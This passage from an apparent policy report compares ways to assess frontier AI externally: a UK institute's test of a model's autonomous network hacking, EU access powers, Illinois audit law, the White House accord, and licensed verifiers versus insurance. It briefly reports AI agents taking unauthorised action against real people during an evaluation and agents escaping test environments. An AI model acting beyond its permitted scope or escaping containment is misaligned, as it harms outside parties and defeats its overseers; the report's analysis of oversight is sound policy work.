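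Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would manage such a streak about once in twenty tries. It is weaker evidence about other networks, because the institute tested just one, and its conditions differed from those of a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones:

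- The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.
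- The models had no internet access.

The setup error matters most because it means the test provided little evidence about breaking in from outside. In the next version, the institute plans to test separately from a starting point outside the network and one inside it. It also regards the result as a minimum, because the model might have passed a harder test.

OpenAI published its own assessment on 17 November, around the time it launched the model. The institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the public got access to the model.

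### What the result obliged anyone to do

Nobody had a legal duty to do anything about the finding.

The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. OpenAI itself set the threshold, decided that the models had crossed it, and chose what to do next.

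OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for riskier security work and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Given the order of events, the government's test may have influenced those precautions, but OpenAI had already rated the previous Astra model as Critical in September and would have needed safeguards anyway. The institute tested the model with those safeguards off, so its main result could not show whether the released product was safe enough.

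Outside OpenAI, the main response was advice. On the day of publication, the NCSC released *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) for every organisation with a network to defend. The advice is useful, and a private assessor would have struggled to get the same attention, but it leaves the work to the organisations that might be attacked.

The US government's role in car safety is an example of stronger public assessment. Its researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards that manufacturers must meet.

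The House of Commons committee that covers business and science published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report lists gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and to stop dangerous development or use. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in early December. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed abroad.

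Reynolds's worry is reasonable for a country that builds few of the leading models and accounts for a modest share of their market. A developer that dislikes a British law could launch late in Britain, or not at all. However, Britain's dependence on these developers also weakens the voluntary system, because a developer that might abandon the British market over a test can more easily stop cooperating with the institute. The disagreement is about how developers would respond to compulsion, and the EU will soon provide some evidence.

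### The EU's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It can do so when the information it has requested from a developer is not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must first consult a board of member-state representatives.

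The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. It can appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to evaluate the model on its behalf, so a public body would choose the assessor even when outsiders do the testing.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Neither the British nor the American institute has comparable powers.

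The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' obligations took effect. Article 92 therefore has little or no track record, and it is too early to know how fast the Commission would act, how much access it would insist on, or whether a developer would challenge a request in court. The Act also allows for a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any formal request. If that works well, the power could have a large effect on developers even if the Commission never formally uses it.

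The EU may also be unable to use its power until late in a model's life. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The British institute got GPT-6.2 Astra for testing about a week before launch by asking OpenAI for it. The AI Office probably could not have compelled OpenAI to provide the model at that stage, and even if it could, the steps in Article 92 would be hard to complete in a week. It may have even less power to obtain models that companies use only internally, which are the ones embedded evaluators are most interested in.

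Voluntary access before release and compulsory access afterwards could work together. A developer has more reason to give generous access before release if a regulator can demand the model later, and a regulator can ask better questions if somebody has already tested the model. Before release, the EU relies partly on a code of practice with its own rule on external evaluators.

### Free of fees, exposed to politics

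A government institute does not rely on the developer for future fees, but like any other unpaid assessor, it still needs early access to the developer's next model.

The Zero Energy report does not show how the British institute would handle this pressure, because it agreed with what OpenAI had already said and the institute risked nothing by agreeing. A better test of the institute's independence would be a case in which a developer rated a model as safe and the institute publicly disagreed before the model's release.

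Its advice to its own government gives a little more reason for confidence. The institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. The institute was blunt even though it depends on developers' goodwill, and it reached the head of government directly, which few private assessors could count on doing. Burnham called for an international agreement in 2027, and about a week after the letter his business secretary rejected compulsory testing in Britain.

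The political risk has already materialised in the United States. The Commerce Department's testing centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the President's advisers. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but it is on record that the reports are missing.

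Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. But an assessor that does not publish cannot reassure anyone outside the government, however good its tests are. Outsiders cannot tell whether it suppressed a finding or never ran the test. The public learned more from METR's heavily redacted reports from inside Anthropic than from the American government over the same months.

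### Staff, secrets and the cost of a good test

Governments also struggle to pay for expertise. The British institute offers lower salaries than the private sector, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has still brought leading technical people into government. Public service and early access to unreleased models presumably make up for some of the difference, but they may not continue to do so as developers' pay rises. Staff who leave mostly go to the companies the government is testing.

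The American centre has turned to partners. In October 2026 the company Scale published a test of models' chemistry risks in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This is a sensible way to stretch $10 million. But Scale has sold training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025, so relying on its expertise may expose a public body to some conflicts of interest.

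Government institutes can draw on secret information that most private assessors lack. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and knows things about real attackers that it would never share with a non-profit under contract. Its review makes it more likely that Zero Energy resembles a network that a competent defender would build. But readers cannot check any part of a test that relies on secret information.

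Tests cost little to run compared with what they cost to build. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000 in computing, but the range took five months to build. The models beat it the first time the institute used it, although the institute had expected it to last much longer. A public assessor therefore needs money mostly for people who can build the next test before the next model arrives, and an annual government budget adjusts slowly to that need.

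The tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026 the British institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation. The models had open internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. The institute's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute disclosed it a week later.

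AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, with help from the NCSC, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its work. AISI deserves credit for its prompt disclosure, but for about two months the country's main public assessor could not run some of its most important tests. The caution also makes tests less realistic in the long run, since real attackers have internet access and the models in Zero Energy did not.

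## Outside AI audits in Illinois law, the EU code and the White House accord

A government with too few assessors of its own can require developers to hire outside ones. Illinois was the first American state to do this. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, after votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. The European Union and the White House have also persuaded developers to promise outside scrutiny, but those commitments are easier to escape.

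### What Illinois requires

The Act's audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks.

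A safety framework is the document in which a developer explains how it will find and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The auditor checks that the developer meets the Act's requirements, which are to publish and follow its framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, report regularly to the state on the risks of models it uses internally, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

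Illinois has adopted the client-pays model, in which the developer picks and pays the auditor. The Act adds some protections: neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. It does not cap the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client or the number of years an auditor can work for that client. The state will charge developers for the cost of administering the Act. It could have collected audit fees the same way and assigned the auditors itself, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest for their pooled fund.

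The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. A lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

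If the two state bodies ask for the report, the Act again entitles them only to a version "with redactions", so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. The Act also does not require the auditor to warn them, or explicitly give the auditor the right to object publicly to a redaction, a right METR has at Anthropic.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate, the fine for skipping the first audit could cost less than the audit. Later fines are higher, and few large companies would want the publicity, but the fines alone are unlikely to persuade a company to get audited.

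An unfavorable audit carries no automatic penalty. It can still be expensive for the developer, because breaking its own framework is a violation and the attorney general could use the report to find where it did so. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who wrongly passes a developer, and it doesn't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

A compliance audit establishes whether a developer did what it promised, while a risk assessment establishes how likely its models are to cause serious harm. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other, as in these invented cases.

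| What happened | Result of a compliance audit | Result of a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The framework promises a quiz about pathogens before each release. The developer runs it and the model scores below the threshold | No deviation | Unknown, because the quiz measures ordinary microbiology |
| The framework promises five demanding tests. The developer runs four, and all of them suggest the model is harmless | Deviation | Probably low |
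| The framework promises extra safeguards above a threshold. The model crosses it, and the developer releases the model without them | Deviation | Possibly high |

The developer in the first row set itself easy requirements and met them. Illinois lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer choose the thresholds, the tests and the level of risk it will accept. A company that expects an annual audit also has a reason to promise less. It can replace "we will run these five tests" with "we will consider appropriate testing", which is very hard to violate. It must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

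The audit is still worth having because, until now, outsiders have mostly been unable to tell whether developers follow their frameworks, and companies would prefer not to announce failures like the one in the third row. A company that weakens its framework must also do so publicly.

The ban on misleading statements may let an auditor go further. If a developer publicly claims that a risk is "very low" but its private evidence does not support that, the auditor, who has access to the evidence, could report the claim as a violation. However, the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably cover Anthropic's public wording about its research speed-up, which METR criticised. METR was assessing the substance, whereas an Illinois auditor might decide that such wording was outside its remit.

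### Who would do the audits

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It does not provide for accreditation, and Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that there is also no licence, registry or disciplinary board. They conclude that Illinois has described "a profession that does not exist". They run an AI assurance company and would benefit if such a profession developed, but their description of the gap is accurate.

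Large accounting firms know much more than specialist evaluators about checking an organisation against a written standard, but much less about advanced models. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects the requirements to shrink the pool of candidate auditors considerably at first and advises developers to start looking for one now.

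How much it shrinks depends on what counts as a "financial interest", which the Act does not define. Malackowski and Malackowski believe the Act rules out evaluators that have research relationships with developers. The text does not go that far, since two organisations can do research together without either having money at stake. Shares in the client would clearly disqualify an auditor. A large consulting contract, or the free model credit that METR receives from several companies, is harder to classify. A strict reading would exclude some of the few organisations that can do the work, while a loose one would let a consulting firm audit a company that spends far more on its other services. Proposals for state-licensed verifiers are meant to settle such questions in advance.

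### The EU code's rule on external evaluators

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to an outside assessment of risk. Its safety and security chapter covers developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 requires developers that sign the code to test their models for those risks and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

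There are two exceptions. Under the first, a developer does not need external evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. This means a company doesn't have to pay to repeat the same tests for a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, and it could miss a new danger if its own tests don't detect it.

The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough and cannot appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this exception could apply often. A company could also abuse it by offering low fees and an impossible timetable so that nobody applies. The AI Office would have to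 judge whether the search was serious.

Signatories to the EU code must send the AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from external evaluators. If they used no external evaluators, they must explain why an exception applied. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The EU regulator therefore receives more information than the public, whereas Illinois entitles both to much the same redacted document.

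The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The AI Act itself requires developers of these models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require an outside evaluator. A developer that ignores Appendix 3.5 therefore does not automatically break the law, though it loses an accepted way to show compliance and must convince the Commission by other means. The Commission can now fine developers that fail to convince it, but whether it will insist on external evaluators is still unknown.

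### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A developer should have internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

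On paper, auditors have a better question to answer under the accord than under Illinois law, because they have to judge whether controls work, not just whether the company followed its own procedure. They can also report bad findings to the board committee. But the accord lacks almost everything else an outside audit needs. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

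The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies (SpaceX attended for xAI). According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

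Four weeks is very little time to find, vet and contract an auditor, especially when six companies are looking at once. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the deadline by naming assessors they already work with, but companies without such arrangements may have to take whoever is available.

The deadline also applies only to hiring the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no date by which they must finish. Illinois has a milder version of this gap, since the Act sets no date for the auditor to deliver the report, and the developer's 30 days to publish it start only on receipt. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a date.

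The published terms also do not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor can see or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. If an auditor finds that the controls do not work, the board committee should make sure they are fixed. But the company could keep training and releasing models in the meantime, and the public might never learn of the failure. A company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it a narrow task, even if it received a damning report in 2028.

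The accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. That would matter in Illinois, where a developer can comply with the state's Act by following federal rules the state has recognised as equivalent. Those rules must include independent audits and incident reporting at least as strict as the state's. The accord as it stands would almost certainly not qualify.

### Laws that only require disclosure

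California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same size thresholds as Illinois. Both require large developers to publish a framework, which according to Latham & Watkins must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Neither law requires an audit, so a developer that hardly uses third parties can say so and still comply.

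Disclosure has some value. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom explain how developers chose and paid their assessors, so even a short statutory description might tell readers something new. It also gives regulators a statement to check, though they would usually need an insider to learn that it was false, which is one reason these laws protect whistleblowers. In California, employees who work on these risks can sue a company that retaliates against them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

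In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits of compliance. An early version of the state's SB 53 would have introduced audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins still listed an audit as "not required" in California and New York.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City already requires private audits of AI software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

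The auditor's central calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75. The auditor reports this ratio and similar ones for race and ethnicity. Federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law does not prohibit an employer from using a tool, however low its ratio. The employer has complied once it has done the audit and published the summary, though it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

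In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the 95% of employers for which they found no report presumably used no such tool, and so did not break the law. The city's rules also cover a tool only if its output carries decisive weight in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer that lets a manager overrule the software can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has read the rules narrowly or is ignoring them.

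Enforcement did little to clear this up. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls that state auditors made about automated hiring tools. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

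Illinois has avoided one of these mistakes by using computing power and revenue to decide which developers its law covers, since these are much harder to argue about than the weight a manager gives to a score. From January 2027, large developers must also register with the state, which will publish a list of them. Officials would easily notice if one of a handful of famous companies failed to file an audit report, but a poor report would be much harder to spot, especially since they receive reports with redactions and have little experience of advanced AI. The comptroller's staff found the other 16 cases by redoing the department's work. Illinois could check its auditors' work in the same way, and might be able to charge developers for this as a cost of administering the Act, but it would first need the right to see what the auditors saw.

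## Proposals for licensed private verifiers and for compulsory insurance

Illinois makes developers hire auditors but does not license the auditors. Some proposals would have the government license private assessors and withdraw the licences of bad ones. Rival proposals would make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that companies buy regulation from licensed private firms. Gillian Hadfield, an academic, was also affiliated with OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but if they leave the details to industry standards bodies, engineers end up settling questions of public values, such as what counts as unfair discrimination.

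Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, though it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government keeps measuring the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke a licence.

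A private regulator of self-driving cars might analyse data from the vehicles to spot dangerous behaviour, require the manufacturer to correct it, and impose fines. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but would have to maintain standards to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would attract investment in better ways to monitor AI, which they doubt the public sector would develop.

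The scheme suits self-driving cars better than it suits the most advanced models. A government can count crashes, but a dangerous model may go years without causing a catastrophe and then cause a very large one. Officials would therefore have to judge private regulators mainly by their tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

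Private regulators may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark expect a government to find it easier to supervise 5 or 10 private regulators than 1,000 companies, but they admit that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. With so few leading developers, the government might have as many regulators to supervise as companies.

### Independent verification organisations

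Fathom, a non-profit, has turned a similar idea into model legislation. It calls the private assessors independent verification organisations, and some versions of the legislation reward developers that pass an assessment.

California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Fathom's own proposal is milder. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes it as a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume a certified developer had taken proper care unless the other side proved otherwise. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them.

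Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours compulsory insurance, objects that a full liability shield encourages a developer to do only what certification requires. If the verifier overlooks a danger, the developer has no legal incentive to fix it. A presumption leaves injured people a chance of winning a lawsuit, although the developer would hold much of the evidence they need.

The most detailed version is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and OpenAI backed its audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would require a developer to use a licensed verifier if, over three years, the developer had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.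 Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need only a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.

The bill avoids several weaknesses of the Illinois Act. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could demand the unredacted evidence, review a redaction they thought too broad, or order a new assessment to check an earlier one. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois Act among the laws this clause targets.

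The standard in the bill is rather strange, because a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that many people would find intolerable. The bill leaves much of the work of valuing those benefits and estimating the chance of disaster to the verifier, whose methods the government must approve. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, wanted elected governments to make this kind of choice.

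The bill protects the verifier from lawsuits, whereas SB 813 would have protected the developer. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue its licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not for carelessness. Some protection may be necessary, since without it one claim could bankrupt a small organisation and few would take the work. But Hadfield and Clark cite credit-rating agencies, which had similar protection before the 2008 financial crisis, as a warning about private oversight.

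### Auditing as a profession

Brundage and colleagues propose a system closer to company auditing, in which for-profit and non-profit auditors would check developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against company policy, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Organisations could form consortia if none had all the necessary expertise.

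Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having clients pay their auditors, but does not propose delaying the whole scheme until one is found.

Auditors' access would depend on how much confidence the audit was meant to provide. It could extend to the model's internal workings, training, use of computing power, company records and interviews with staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and summarise it for them. The summaries would need careful checking, because AI agents were unreliable in the investigation at OpenAI in July.

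The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What it involves | When it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company | Now, as a baseline for all advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the whole company | Soon, for the leading developers |
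| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | After further research |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | After further research |

These levels would help readers distinguish a four-day test from a long investigation, since a developer can call both external assessment. They also show how limited today's audits are, because even AAL-2 could not rule out that a company had seriously misled its auditor. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, such as after a major model update.

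Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work from such audits. These contributors know the practical problems well, but they are not neutral about how much auditing is needed.

### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

Weil's main objection to licensed verifiers is that competition would push standards down. The argument needs five premises:

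1. The developer chooses and pays its verifier.
2. Some verifiers are more lenient than others, and developers can find out which.
3. A lenient verifier's certificate is worth as much to the developer as a strict one's.
4. Verifiers need the developer's business.
5. Leniency is unlikely to cost a verifier more than the business it brings in.

If all five are true, strict verifiers lose clients until they relax their standards or close. Weil compares this to how credit-rating agencies competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated.

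The first premise is true of the FRONTIER Act, and the second would probably become true after a few rounds of reports. The fourth is especially likely because there are so few developers to serve. The third is more doubtful, because customers might prefer a certificate from a verifier known to be strict. Weil expects this pressure to be weak, since much of the harm from a rogue model could fall on people who never bought it. Licensing might weaken it further by giving every certificate the same legal standing.

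Most replies therefore dispute the first or the fifth premise. Fathom emphasises that every verifier would be held to the same public standard and could lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act has a good rule that a verifier must lose its licence if a model it has passed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Reporting problems would then be the safest course for verifiers, provided the government was likely to discover any that they left out.

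Weil responds that governments would use private verifiers because they lack expertise, but would need that same expertise to police them. He is partly right, but rechecking a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than doing them all. Hadfield and Clark also expect verifiers to expose rivals that cheat. A harder problem is that there may be only two or three verifiers, so officials might hesitate to revoke a licence if that left a developer with nobody qualified to assess it.

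A public body could assign a verifier at random from those qualified, so that the developer has no say in the choice. Researchers have tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, while also paying the auditors from a common fund. The selection would have to account for specialisms, since an expert on biological weapons may know little about network security. If very few verifiers were available, the developer could often guess which one would be chosen.

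Making verifiers liable for their mistakes would discourage leniency. Katja Langenbucher, a professor of financial regulation, argues against strict liability, under which a verifier would pay for harm even if it had been careful. Her *AI Gatekeepers* points out that AI has no settled equivalent of accounting principles, so verifiers could be sued over standards that nobody had agreed. They might respond with excessive and inefficient checks. She prefers accreditation, rules on independence and disclosure of testing methods. However, she also thinks that new firms have little reputation to lose and therefore good reason to please their clients. This strengthens the case for some penalty, and liability for negligence would be a possible middle course between strict liability and the near-immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

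### Paying assessors from a common fund

Pooled payment also undermines the first premise. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what the largest American companies pay their financial auditors.

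The administrator would choose and pay the assessors, as in the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. It would be an independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum for the initial funding.

Voluntary funding would be quick to set up, but developers could then put pressure on the fund instead of the assessor. A developer angry about a report could reduce its contribution, and the administrator might start to prefer less critical assessors. A compulsory levy would be safer, and the FRONTIER Act already provides for fees from developers to cover the cost of registering them.

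### Insurance and the early history of Underwriters Laboratories

Weil would replace licensed verifiers with insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money on claims, while one that overestimated it would lose the client to a competitor. Insurers could hire the same experts as verifiers and make cover conditional on safety improvements. A large new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment.

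His historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, with backing from fire insurers. Electricity was a new cause of fires, and insurers paid when buildings burned, so they wanted accurate tests and had no reason to favor manufacturers.

Manufacturers now pay UL, which looks like the client-pays model. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want a mark they can trust. He expects much less pressure from buyers in AI, where bystanders may bear the harm.

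UL's early years are good evidence that insurers will pay for honest testing when they bear the losses. But fires are frequent, so a fire insurer soon learns whether its tests work. An insurer could cover AI developers for a decade without learning whether it had judged the risk of a biological attack correctly.

Insurers also need to know what they are covering, but they cannot currently tell which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed good ways to verify their clients' security. Weil is more optimistic and notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Start-ups are also competing to offer cover, according to the Institute for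 Law & AI. These policies mostly cover much smaller losses, such as those from a chatbot's mistakes.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work unless developers are liable for harm, since an insurer has little risk to price if nobody can successfully sue its client. Compulsory insurance would therefore fit badly with a law like SB 813. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, acknowledges that people still debate how far insurance can regulate behaviour as well as spread losses.

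### Losses too large to insure

The insurer's incentive fails when the damage exceeds what it can pay. In a hypothetical example, an insurer has $10 billion available for claims, and a developer's models create three separate risks.

| Damage if it happens | Chance in a year | Expected damage per year | Expected cost to the insurer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
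| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | $5 billion | $50 million |

The trillion-dollar risk carries 50 times the expected damage of the $10 billion one but costs the insurer half as much. A safeguard that halved the trillion-dollar risk would save society an expected $2.5 billion a year and the insurer $25 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

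Weil concedes that for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He still expects insurance to help, because better containment and security reduce both small losses and large ones. That is plausible for AI agents that escape their test environments, as they did at OpenAI in July, but less plausible for AI help with biological weapons, where there may be no smaller claims to draw insurers' attention.

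He and others have suggested ways to cover more of the gap:

- **Shared liability.** Every developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. This would give developers a reason to watch each other, but their combined wealth would still set a limit.
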